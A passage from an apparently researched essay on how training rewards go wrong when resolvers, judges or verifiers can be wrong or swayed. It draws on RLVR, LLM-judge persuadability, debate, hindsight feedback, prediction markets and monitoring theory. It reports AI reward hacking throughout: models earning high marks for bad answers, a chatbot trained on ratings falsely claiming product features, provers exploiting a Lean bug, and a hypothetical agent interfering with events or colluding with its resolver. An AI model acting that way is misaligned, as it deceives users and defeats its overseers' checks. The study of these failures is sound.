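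Gupta and Joshi acknowledge that the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, whose scores on older mathematics tests are suspect. The models rarely had more than 32 billion parameters, most of the tasks were mathematical, and several important results come from a single run. Nobody had yet published a training study of checkers for agents, which carry out long tasks and may be able to interfere with the checking. The survey can therefore show which kinds of error are dangerous, but its percentages can't be assumed to hold for a forecasting model or a much more capable system. A more capable model may find weaknesses that these models missed, but it may also have less need to exploit them.

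### Can a designer notice?

A designer might hope to spot the problem by watching the training run. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that this does not work in general. They assume a fixed checker that accepts every right answer and also some wrong ones. The share of answers that are right is then:

share right = share accepted × share of accepted answers that are right

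The reward depends only on the share of answers the resolver accepts. Suppose that share rises from 60% to 80%, while the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 70% to 40%. The reward goes up by a third, but the share of all answers that are both accepted and right drops from 42% to 32%.

In a simple simulation, the result depended on what share of the accepted answers were wrong when training began. At 10%, reward and accuracy rose together. At 30%, accuracy rose for a while and then fell, and at 50%, it fell throughout. Wrong answers that earn rewards become more common, and the more common they are, the more they influence the next update.

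The designer can't detect this from the record of a training run, which contains the questions, the model's answers and the checker's verdicts. If the checker accepts the same answers, the record is identical whether all of them are right or some are wrong, so the designer can't tell which by analyzing it. More verdicts from the same checker don't help. Someone has to find out another way which answers are right, if only by reading a few of them.

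Moya and colleagues tried this with a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a puzzle about replacing digits. The checker looked at only part of the answer, and each question came with a wrong hint that would pass the check. After 20 rounds of ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. They then audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and adjusted the training to discourage the wrong ones. This raised the share of correct answers to 95.2%, close to the 97.2% they got by auditing every accepted answer.

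The audits worked because they compared each answer with the correct one. An auditor with the same blind spot as the checker would have approved the same wrong answers.

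## How a claimant can influence the resolver, and whether a judge is easier to influence

The parity claim is that outcome-based rewards are no better protected from persuasion than judge-based ones. Testing it means tracing how a claimant (the person or system whose claim is at stake) could influence whoever decides.

### Three routes

A claimant can give the resolver an argument, change the evidence the resolver will find, or influence the wording of the criteria. In the central bank example, a model might write an essay arguing that an announcement on 29 June counts as a cut. It might get a misleading story onto a financial news site. Or, if it can propose its own questions, it might ask whether the bank will "move towards lower rates", which almost any speech could satisfy.

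| Route | Judge who reads the claimant's case | Resolver who sees only the criteria and later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | Open by design | Closed |
| Sources | Open if the judge looks things up | Open if the claimant can publish, edit or put pressure on them |
| Criteria | Open, because the claimant can argue about what the question means | Closed if someone else fixed the wording beforehand |

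Medical researchers call an assessor "blinded" if the assessor doesn't know which treatment a patient received. A resolver that sees only the criteria and later evidence is similarly blinded, because it doesn't know what the claimant said.

Turtel and colleagues close all three routes, because the resolver never sees the forecasts, the model doesn't write the questions, and the events were over before training began. FutureWorld asks about events that haven't happened yet, so it lacks the last protection, but a forecast can't change the next day's news if it stays inside the training system.

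A resolver may still see the claimant's argument when a reward is called "outcome-based". If a language model checks a mathematical solution by reading it, the model is the resolver, and the argument can sway it as it could sway a judge. Polymarket's token holders are also exposed to such arguments, because traders argue their case on Discord before a vote.

### How easily arguments sway a judge

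The parity claim would gain support if judges were hard to persuade, because preventing claimants from arguing their case to the judge would then achieve little. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested how persuadable language models are, using 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Each case had at least one dissenting judge, so competent lawyers could disagree about the answer.

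Four language models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments, covering both sides of every case. Suttle and Lillis then gave 20 judge set-ups (different models, or the same model with more or less time to reason) the facts of a case and two opposing arguments from different advocates. They assigned the sides at random. If a judge paid no attention to the arguments, each advocate would therefore win about half the time. They measured how far the results departed from that:

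persuadability = |wins for advocate A − wins for advocate B| / (2 × number of trials)

If A wins 75 trials out of 100, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. A score of 0 means the advocates won equally often, and 0.5 means one of them always won.

Every judge scored above zero by more than chance would explain. On average across all pairings, the stronger advocate won between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on the judge. The best advocate beat the worst between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

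Suttle and Lillis also swapped the order of the two arguments. In another test, they gave the judge only an argument against the verdict it had reached by itself. The table shows five of the judges.

| Judge | Stronger advocate wins | Verdict changes when the order is swapped | Verdict changes after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 61% | 11% | 7% |
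| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 69% | 24% | 74% |
| GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning | 59% | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5 nano favoured the stronger advocate least of the five in the first column, probably because it could not tell which argument was stronger rather than because it resisted persuasion. The other columns show that it gave way to most one-sided arguments, and that its verdict changed more often than not when the same two arguments appeared in the opposite order.

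The larger models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were much steadier, and newer models may be steadier still. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict 55% of the time, up from 11%, when the test presented the opposing argument as a reply to the model's earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user.

A judge can be persuaded without being fooled. These cases have no agreed right answer, and the law expects judges to hear both sides and to be open to changing their minds. The content of the arguments also seems to have mattered a little. When an advocate that had seen the arguments from the real case argued against a copy of itself that had not, the informed advocate won more often in all eight match-ups, although only one of these differences was statistically significant by itself. A good judge should respond to such information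 but not to the order of the arguments, which carries no information.

Training puts a judge under more pressure than this, because the system can practise on the judge thousands of times. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models against judges that reason before scoring. The models learned to earn high marks for bad answers, both from a stronger reference judge and from another model not used in the training. A second model asked to confirm a judge's verdicts may therefore repeat the judge's mistakes. Some of this overlap may arise because the researchers had taught the training judges to imitate the reference judge's reasoning.

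### What an opponent adds

Debate is meant to make persuasion safer. In an influential test, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people and models questions about science fiction stories they had not read. Each question had one right answer and one plausible wrong answer. Either two models that had read the story argued for opposite answers, or a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

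Model judges chose the right answer 48% of the time without help, 54% with one adviser and 76% with a debate. The figures for human judges were 60%, 78% and 88%.

Khan and colleagues then made the speakers more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made the judge less accurate when it heard from a single adviser, but more accurate when it heard a debate, because debaters improved more when defending the right answer than the wrong one.

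However, the debaters could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. This blocked one way of misleading the judge about the story. Few legal or political arguments come with a similar check, which may be one reason the judges in the legal tests were so sensitive to the advocate. Khan and colleagues also selected persuasive arguments but did not train the debaters to produce them.

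Later results have been more mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that the benefit depends on who is judging. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, adding a critic raised its peak accuracy less than half as much as replacing the judge with a program that had the answer key. On that task, the outcome-based reward was harder to influence than a judge helped by a critic. But the comparison was possible only because someone had written an answer key, and debate is meant for questions that have none.

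### Feedback after the consequences

Hindsight can also help protect a judge. Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a judge-based method in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. People usually give this feedback right after the conversation, when they can only guess how the advice will turn out, so the chatbot can improve its ratings by making people too optimistic about its advice.

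Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried asking for the feedback later. In their main experiment, a chatbot advised a shopper on three products, such as televisions. The chatbot could see all the products' features, but the shopper had to ask about them. The shopper had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and decided whether to buy. During training, a language model played the shopper and rated the service either immediately or after learning how the purchase had turned out, depending on the version of the training.

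Liang and colleagues scored the shopper's actual performance as 0 if it bought nothing and −1 if it bought a product that did not meet the requirement. If it bought a suitable product, its score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price it paid, so buying the cheapest one scored 1.

During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the real benefit to the shopper fell. In one example, none of three televisions had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while the one trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

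Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to use chatbots trained in the two ways.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People's rating before they learned the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People's rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they found out what they had bought. A judge-based reward that used those first ratings would have rewarded the honest chatbot about as much as the other. Buying nothing would have scored 0, and people who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings scored less than that on average.

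Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to what the feedback depends on. An immediate rating depends on the shopper's beliefs about the product, which the chatbot shapes. In the hindsight version, a simulator supplies the outcome without reading the conversation. The simulator may make mistakes, but the chatbot can't affect them by exaggerating, so it has nothing to gain from it. Turtel and colleagues make the same argument about their resolver.

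The chatbot can still affect what the shopper buys, but that is the influence an adviser is supposed to have. If it recommends a better television, the shopper gets a better outcome, and the rating should go up.

These results count against the parity claim, but they come from an easy case. The simulator had accurate information about every product, and whether a television has 8K resolution is a clear matter of fact. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold in several stages over a long period. Also, the people giving hindsight ratings had seen the outcome but still remembered what the chatbot had told them, so they were not blinded.

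### Assessors who know which side they are scoring

Clinical trials help show whether that matters. An assessor examines each patient after treatment and records whether the patient has improved. In some trials, two assessors examine the same patients, but only one assessor knows who received the new treatment. Any consistent difference between their records must come from something other than the patients.

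Asbjørn Hróbjartsson, a Danish specialist in medical evidence, has worked on several reviews of such trials. One of them, *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012), looked at yes-or-no outcomes that required judgment. Assessors who knew which treatment patients had received exaggerated its effect by 36% on average, measured by the odds ratio (the odds of the outcome in one group divided by the odds in the other). In the median trial, they agreed with blinded assessors on 78% of patients, and the exaggeration came from misclassifying a median of only 3% of patients.

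An invented trial shows how so few errors can matter. In two groups of 100 patients, the blinded assessor records an improvement in 60 treated patients and 50 untreated ones. The other assessor adds three improvements to the treated group and removes three from the untreated group. Only 3% of the verdicts have changed, but the gap has grown from 10 patients to 16. The errors add up because they all favour the treatment, whereas random errors would mostly cancel out. A designer who checked only how often two resolvers agreed could easily miss this bias.

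Other reviews of trials with both kinds of assessor found the same tendency. Hróbjartsson's *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* examined symptoms that assessors score on a scale and put the exaggeration at 68%, with a very wide interval of 14% to 230%. Salazar, Moustgaard and colleagues found 29% in a more recent analysis of 66 trials and 9,451 patients. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, combined three earlier studies of this kind and found 14%, with an interval of 8% to 19%. They rated the certainty of that result as moderate.

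But *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects* (2020), a large comparison of trials that used blinding with different trials that did not, found no evidence of an average difference. According to the paper, blinding may matter less than people believe, or the method may have missed an effect. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* notes that trials with and without blinding may differ in other ways that hide the bias. Studies that compare two assessors of the same patients avoid that problem, so they are better evidence that the bias exists. They may overstate how common it is, though, if researchers tend to appoint a second assessor when they already expect bias.

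*Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) concluded that flaws in trial design distort subjective outcomes the most. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* points out that even an assessor who knows the treatment is unlikely to be wrong about whether a patient has died.

The assessors in these trials could examine the patient, but knowing which treatment the patient had received still biased some of their decisions, even without anyone arguing with them. Access to the outcome therefore does not fully protect a resolver from bias if it also knows what the claimant said. A resolver reading a bank's interest rate from its website is like an assessor recording deaths, and probably needs little protection. A resolver deciding whether an outfit is a suit would be safer not knowing the forecast.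 This is only an analogy, since doctors may hope that a treatment works and a language model may have no comparable hopes. But Claude Sonnet's reaction to disagreement shows that models have leanings too.

### Pressure on a source

Even a resolver who knows nothing about the claimant needs a source for the facts. On 10 March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for *The Times of Israel*, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near the city of Beit Shemesh. Polymarket was taking bets on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and an intercepted missile would not count as a strike. According to Common Dreams' *'Bone-Chilling': Gamblers ‘Vowing to Kill’ Journalist Unless He Changes Iran War Report* (2026), people had bet more than $14 million on that question by 16 March.

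Strangers began asking Fabian to change "missile" to "interceptor fragment", which would have helped the No side. He checked with military sources, who confirmed that it was a missile. Someone circulated a forged email in which he appeared to promise a correction. Protos' *Polymarket users try manipulate Israeli journalist with death threats, report* describes how another bettor offered a journalist at a different publication a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian to change the report. Fabian then received death threats that included details about his family.

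Fabian refused and went to the police. ReadWrite's *Death threats over Polymarket bet spark scrutiny* reports that Polymarket condemned the threats, banned the accounts involved and promised to pass their details to the authorities. When Protos wrote about the case, the market had twice come out as Yes, and the token holders had not yet made the final decision.

The attempt failed because one reporter refused to change his report, although he told *The Washington Post* that he had considered it, according to Crooks and Liars' *Reporter's Life Threatened Over Report That Affected Polymarket* (2026). If he had changed it, an honest resolver who had never heard from the bettors could have read the altered report and recorded the wrong answer. Blinding would not have prevented this, but checking several independent sources might have, since rescue services and video footage also recorded the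 strike.

The bettors were people with money at stake. A forecasting model without internet access could not have done any of this, but an agent that can send emails or publish articles has some of the same means. An agent can also influence the event itself. If it forecasts that a small company will cancel a product and then persuades the company to do so, the resolver will correctly record that the forecast came true. Rewarding the agent for that true forecast teaches it to interfere.

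### What blinding leaves open

Public argument can reach a blinded resolver even if nobody contacts it. The rules for the market on Zelensky's suit relied on a consensus of credible reporting, so anyone who changed how journalists described the outfit could change the correct answer under those rules. A resolver that searches the web may also find articles that repeat both sides' arguments in a dispute. If many people consult the model whose forecasts are being scored, some of those articles may repeat its views. Using only sources published before the model existed would prevent this but would limit training to old questions.

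A resolver can also make the same mistakes as the claimant without any contact between them. Suppose a forecasting model and its resolver come from the same underlying model, and both answer No when no newspaper has reported a new sanction. If a sanction was imposed but not reported, the forecaster predicts No, the resolver records No, and training rewards the mistake. Blinding doesn't prevent this, because it only stops the forecaster from influencing the resolver. Using a resolver from another company would help only partly, since the models in Kota's test came from different companies and still tended to fail on the same questions.

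The parity claim is therefore wrong about many ordinary forecasting questions, where a designer can close all three routes. It is much closer to the truth when the agent can alter the evidence, or when a model declares the "outcome" after reading the agent's own account of its work.

Blinding also keeps out arguments that can contain useful information. In the story experiment, human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, but would have been right 60% of the time without hearing any arguments. A resolver asked about a rate cut loses almost nothing by ignoring the forecaster, since it can read the bank's announcement. But a resolver that has to fill a gap in the criteria may need to hear arguments, which would give some advantage to whoever argues best.

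## What lets the chain of resolvers stop

A resolver can be wrong even when the claimant is kept away from it, so somebody has to check it. According to premise 4 of the objection, whoever checks is another resolver who can also be wrong. A designer who knew about resolvers only from what other resolvers said would never have a reason to trust a reward. How much more the designer has to know to have such a reason is partly a mathematical question.

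### A theorem on the objector's side

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose reward signal may be wrong. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

In their model, each situation the agent can be in, called a state, has a true reward between 0 and 1. The agent sees only an observed reward, which a "corruption function" computes from the state and the true reward. This function might leave rewards unchanged in the kitchen but change every reward to 1 in the shower. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew everything from the start.

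"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves a "no free lunch" theorem for an agent that cannot rule out any pattern of true rewards or any corruption function. However clever the agent is, its worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

The proof pairs every possible world with a mirror image. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 per minute in the shower and 0 per minute when it cleans. In one world these readings are correct. In the mirror world, cleaning is worth 1 and the shower 0, but the corruption function swaps them. The robot sees the same readings in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. If it spends 70 of its 100 minutes in the shower, it earns a true reward of 70 in one world and 30 in the other. The two totals always add to 100, so in one of the worlds the robot misses at least 50 of the 100 it could have earned.

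By the same reasoning, a designer who has no idea how a resolver goes wrong can't tell a perfect resolver from one that reverses every verdict, and a second resolver of equally unknown quality doesn't help. This is the best support for premise 4. But Everitt and colleagues call their result unsurprising, because if every kind of corruption is possible, observed rewards have no connection to true ones. Designers usually know more, since they can at least see that a resolver reports last year's interest rates correctly.

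However, knowing that errors are rare is not enough. Everitt and colleagues also consider much easier worlds, where only a few states are corrupt, the agent can go anywhere and stay there, and high true rewards are common. They prove that an agent that maximises observed reward can still settle in a corrupt state. So can a more careful agent that treats observed reward only as evidence of the true reward, because it has no way to learn which states are corrupt. With 100 states at risk, either agent can end up missing 0.99 of a possible reward of 1 at every step. In experiments with errors planted in checkers, a fault could likewise ruin training if the model was able to seek it out.

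### Looking from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it. The robot's only information about the shower comes from a sensor that fails there, so nothing contradicts the false reading. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which the agent can also learn about a state while it is somewhere else. For example, while the robot is in the kitchen and its sensor works, a supervisor might tell it what standing in the shower is worth.

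They show the difference with two states, A and B, whose rewards are each 0 or 1. The agent knows that at most one state is corrupt.

| Feedback | What the agent sees in A | What it sees in B | Possible true rewards (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A is worth 0 | B is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | A is worth 0, B is worth 1 | A is worth 0, B is worth 1 | (0, 1) |

With ordinary feedback, either reading could be the false one, but with decoupled feedback, any answer other than (0, 1) would require both states to be corrupt, which the agent knows is impossible.

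More generally, suppose at most q states are corrupt. The agent can learn all the true rewards if it can observe each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. If q is 2, for instance, observations from five different states are enough, because at least three must be correct and those three will agree.

A resolver that reads a central bank's website gives decoupled feedback on a forecast, because nothing in the forecast changes what the website shows. Besides decoupling, the theorem requires the designer to know that a particular source is safe, or to know a limit on how many sources are bad. It also requires that errors depend on where the observer is and not on what it observes. Everitt and colleagues think this is reasonable for faulty sensors, but they suggest that a supervisor's systematic misjudgements need different assumptions. If every newspaper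 repeats the same false government statement, for example, consulting more newspapers does not help.

The chain of resolvers can end without an infallible resolver if the designer knows something about how errors arise. Practical methods differ in what the designer needs to know.

### Proof checkers

A designer can use a resolver that does not respond to arguments. One example is the kernel of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. The kernel is a program that checks whether a proof establishes a statement, and the author's confidence or fame does not affect the result. But someone has to write the statement in Lean first, and the kernel does not check whether the statement means what they intended.

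Gupta and Joshi point to an audit of this problem, *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), which examined five collections of Lean problems that developers use to test AI systems. Automatic checks on 13 versions of these collections, with 10,318 problems in total, produced 4,833 warnings, and a machine could confirm the fault in 398 cases.

These numbers are not error rates. The audit counted different versions of the same collection separately, one problem could set off several warnings, and some of the warnings were false alarms. More than half of the 398 confirmed faults came from one collection of 325 problems. Still, the audit found many ways for a statement to go wrong:

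- Lean's conventions can change a problem without anyone noticing. In its arithmetic of natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0.
- One combinatorics problem included conditions that nothing could satisfy. Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so a system could "prove" the theorem without doing any combinatorics.
- Another problem was already wrong in English, because the source had swapped two variables in the solution to an equation. A faithful translation would only have preserved the mistake.

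An AI system called Aristotle exposed a similar fault in a Lean version of Problem 124 from a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The statement was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof of it. The proof was valid but did not answer his question. An AI prover can therefore exploit a faulty statement, but a surprisingly easy proof can also alert people to the fault.

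Faulty problem statements can make a system look worse or better than it is. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two AI provers on 20 problems with confirmed faults that made them impossible to prove, and neither prover solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other two. In a different collection, correcting statements that were too weak lowered the provers' scores.

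In training, an impossible statement mostly wastes effort because the algorithm has no successful attempt to reinforce. A statement that is too easy is more dangerous because it rewards the model for solving the wrong problem. If the same mistake recurs across many statements, the model can learn to look for it.

The software around the kernel can also have faults. A bug in older versions of Lean let one command report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked. At least three of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's claimed proofs relied on this bug. Lean's developers have since fixed it, and the Lean community has released a stricter program for evaluating proofs. Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect provers trained by reinforcement learning to find any such loophole that increases their reward.

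Someone still has to compare each formal statement with the original problem, and models cannot yet replace an expert. On a test set of 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the faults, but only 24% of the faults it reported were real. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that models flag suspicious statements and people make the final decision.

A proof checker therefore confines most of the judgment to the statement being proved. People can settle that statement before any system tries to prove it, so the system's argument cannot influence them. The designer still has to trust that the statement is faithful and that the software works, but does not have to judge every proof.

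### A resolver fixed in advance

Most claims about the world can't be written in Lean, but a designer can decide beforehand exactly how a resolver will work. In a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail*, Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford who advises technology companies, proposes this for prediction markets. Whoever creates a market would specify the version of a language model, its exact prompt and the sources it may use. A blockchain would store these choices so that nobody could change them later. Traders could inspect them and stay out of the market if they disliked them. The model's answer to the prompt would then decide who got the money.

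This would prevent some of the problems Polymarket has had. The platform could not issue a note that changed how people read the rules after they had bought shares, as traders say it did in the market on Strategy's bitcoin. The decision also would not depend on voters who had bet on the result.

Hall admits that someone could still plant stories in the sources the model reads. He describes a market on territory in Ukraine that relied on an online map, which someone allegedly edited to change the result. Several independent sources would be harder to corrupt. But publishing the model and prompt may help an attacker, who could test forged articles on an identical copy until one worked.

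Hall argues that the resolver model "doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable", because traders can allow for its known habits. That may be good enough for a market, but it is a weaker defence of using the resolver's answers as a training reward, because a forecasting model would also learn to predict the resolver's regular mistakes. Committing to the resolver in advance protects it from pressure during a dispute, but its answers can still be wrong.

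It also prevents anyone from correcting a rule that fails to serve its purpose. In one market, people bet on when a US government shutdown would end, and the rules relied on the website of the Office of Personnel Management, which manages federal staff. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the agency did not update its website until the 13th. People who correctly predicted the 12th lost their bets. A fixed model instructed to follow the website would have made the same decision, whereas a resolver with some discretion could have considered the question's purpose.

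More flexible instructions would bring judgment back. Before Venezuela's presidential election, people traded more than $6 million on who would win. The government then declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. If the rules mention both official information and credible reporting without ranking them, the model has to choose between them.

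Hall writes that his scheme would involve no discretionary judgment calls, but in a case like this the model would make one. The benefit is that nobody could influence it with new instructions once the dispute had begun. People would still have to decide which models to trust and when to replace them. Hall accepts this, and suggests trying models on markets with little money at stake to build a record.

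### Questions with known answers

That record is useful only if someone knows what the right answers were. In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012), the economist David Rahman considers monitors whose work takes effort and whose observations nobody else can see. He shows how a few known answers can keep such a monitor honest even when nobody watches it.

In the 2010 working paper, Rahman starts with Ann, who owns a restaurant and is too busy to check every night whether the money in the till matches the bills, so she hires Bob to do it. The obvious ways of paying Bob don't work. If he gets a bonus for finding a mismatch, he can report one without looking, and a bonus for finding no mismatch has the same problem. If his pay doesn't depend on what he reports, he has no reason to lie, but he also has no reason to check.

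In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. She pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch on those nights, and only if he reports none on the others. Bob doesn't know which kind of night it is, so he has to count the money to be sure of his wage.

In a second, numerical example, Friday is a worker and Robinson is his monitor. The owner secretly tells Friday to work with probability μ and to be idle otherwise. Robinson then reports whether Friday worked. If his report matches the owner's instruction, he earns 1/μ for reporting work or 1/(1 − μ) for reporting idleness. Otherwise he earns nothing. Watching Friday takes Robinson effort equivalent to 1 unit of pay. The table shows what happens if μ is 0.9 and Friday does as he is told.

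| What Robinson does | Pay if Friday worked (90%) | Pay if Friday was idle (10%) | Average pay | Effort saved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watches and tells the truth | 1.11 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Doesn't watch, always reports work | 1.11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Doesn't watch, always reports idleness | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

At these rates Robinson does equally well whether he watches or guesses, so slightly higher pay would make watching his best choice. No one needs to monitor him, because the owner already knows the answer he is being paid to find.

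Rahman then considers every other way a monitor might depart from instructions. A contract like Robinson's can discourage any departure that changes the pattern of reports in at least one situation the owner can create. The remaining departures leave the pattern unchanged whatever the workers do, so the owner can still tell from the reports whether the workers are doing their jobs, and the monitor is still monitoring. For example, the designer would lose nothing if a resolver read a reliable summary instead of a bank's full announcement, provided this gave the same verdicts in every possible case.

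The monitor may then depart from that behaviour in another undetectable way, and so on, which looks like another regress. Rahman shows that this regress ends if people have a finite number of possible actions, because at least one way of monitoring leaves no alternative that is both profitable and undetectable. So the owner can discourage the departures that matter and ignore the rest.

The owner could also cheat, for instance by lying about the secret instructions to avoid paying. Rahman describes a version with a second worker, in which the three employees pay only one another. The owner's costs are then the same whatever happens, so the owner has no reason to lie.

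Organisations already use such tests. US airport security staff see images of bombs superimposed on their screens, and people who rate pictures on Amazon's Mechanical Turk sometimes receive pictures whose quality is already known. A designer can add questions with undisputed answers to a resolver's work. If the designer is training the resolver, they can reward correct answers to these questions, as in Robinson's contract. If the resolver is a fixed model, the designer can use the questions to measure its error rate. A resolver that errs on 5% of questions would have a 4.6% chance of getting all 60 of 60 test questions right.

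The resolver must not be able to recognise a test. Questions about old events may not meet this condition, because a language model can remember the answer and pass without reading any sources, as Robinson could pass without doing the work if Friday told him about his instructions. The tests must also resemble the real questions, a condition Collins and Franklin argued about when they discussed calibration.

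Rahman's payments can become very large too. If the owner tells Friday to be idle only one time in a thousand, Robinson has to receive 1,000 for reporting it. Rahman also acknowledges that the contract is vulnerable to collusion. A modified version gives Friday no reason to tell Robinson what the owner said, but it can't stop Robinson from buying the information.

*Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion by focusing on collusion. In its model, guardians have no ethical motives, each monitors another in a chain, and neighbours can make corrupt deals to avoid punishment. Monitoring is then impossible unless rewards or punishments can be unlimited.

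The two results do not conflict, because they make different assumptions about collusion. A designer who wants to rely on Rahman's result should keep the test answers secret and prevent the forecasting model and the resolver from communicating. Training the model and the resolver on a shared reward would also be risky, since they might learn to help each other without anyone arranging it.

### Appeals

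Courts and prediction markets do not check every ruling. They wait for someone to object. Suppose someone appeals each ruling with probability q, and every appeal leads to a new ruling. There is always a first ruling. There is a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, so the expected number is:

1 + q + q² + q³ + … = 1 / (1 − q)

If people appeal 10% of rulings, each question gets 1.11 rulings on average. At 50% the average is 2, and at 90% it is 10. So a chain can have no fixed limit and still be short on average.

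The formula assumes that q stays the same from one ruling to the next, but the questions that reach a second round are usually harder or more valuable than the rest. In Nechepurenko's count of Polymarket disputes, traders objected to less than 1% of first proposals but to nearly one in five replacement proposals. In an extreme case, if people appealed only 1% of first rulings but every ruling after that, 99% of questions would end after one ruling, yet the average number of rulings would be infinite. Someone who can appeal cheaply and has a lot to lose may never stop voluntarily. Polymarket prevents this by ending disputes with a vote of token holders, so the quality of the result then depends on the quality of the vote.

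A short chain is not necessarily an accurate one either. Let e be the share of rulings that are wrong, a the chance that someone appeals a wrong ruling, and b the chance that someone appeals a right one. If every new ruling is independent of the last, then:

share of final rulings that are wrong = e(1 − a) / [e(1 − a) + (1 − e)(1 − b)]

The table shows what this means when each ruling has a 5% chance of being wrong.

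| Wrong rulings appealed | Right rulings appealed | Average rulings per question | Final rulings that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 1.06 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 1% | 1.04 | 2.6% |
| 10% | 10% | 1.11 | 5.0% |
| 1% | 10% | 1.11 | 5.5% |

Appeals help only if people are more likely to challenge wrong rulings than right ones. If they appeal whenever they lose money, the extra rulings don't improve the results. If wrong rulings are so persuasive that hardly anyone challenges them, appeals can make the results slightly worse.

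New resolvers also tend to repeat earlier resolvers' mistakes. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that nine leading language models acting as judges were worth only about two independent votes. If every resolver makes the same errors, the final error rate stays at 5% however many times people appeal.

An appeal can replace a better answer with a worse one. According to a16z crypto, the market on Zelensky's suit first resolved to Yes, which was easier to defend under its rules, and changed to No only after token holders disputed it. For appeals to improve a reward, the later resolver needs better evidence or different weaknesses from the earlier one, and someone has to be looking for mistakes. A training run has no traders to dispute its results, so the designer has to provide a person or program that does.

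### Buying a few true answers

A designer could also settle a small share of questions with a slower, more reliable method and use a quick resolver for the rest. Researchers have tested this on mathematics, where they can compare it with training on a complete answer key.

In these experiments, the resolver that takes little effort to use is often the model itself. It attempts a problem several times, and the training treats its most common answer as correct. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, found that this training works at first and then collapses. When the most common answer is wrong, training makes it more common and so produces more wrong labels. Training remained stable when the researchers hid the wrong labels from the model, so those labels seem to have caused the collapse.

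They then obtained true answers for 20% of the problems. The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests for three sizes of the Qwen3 model.

| Source of the labels | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Most common answer | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| True answers for a random 20%, most common answer for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
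| True answers for a targeted 20%, doubtful problems dropped | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| True answers for every problem | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Checking a random fifth of the problems made almost no difference. CARE, the targeted method, uses small classifiers to predict which of the model's common answers are right. It keeps those, obtains true answers where a correction would change the training signal most, and drops the remaining problems. With the largest model, this recovered nearly all the benefit of a full answer key.

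Choosing the right problems to check was only part of the reason. Wang and colleagues also tested an idealised version that used the full answer key to choose where corrections would matter most. It did worse than CARE, probably because it kept the wrong labels on the problems it had not corrected. Randomly chosen true answers also worked better when the model trained on them alone. A designer who can make only a few checks may therefore do better to discard doubtful questions than to train on them with unreliable rewards.

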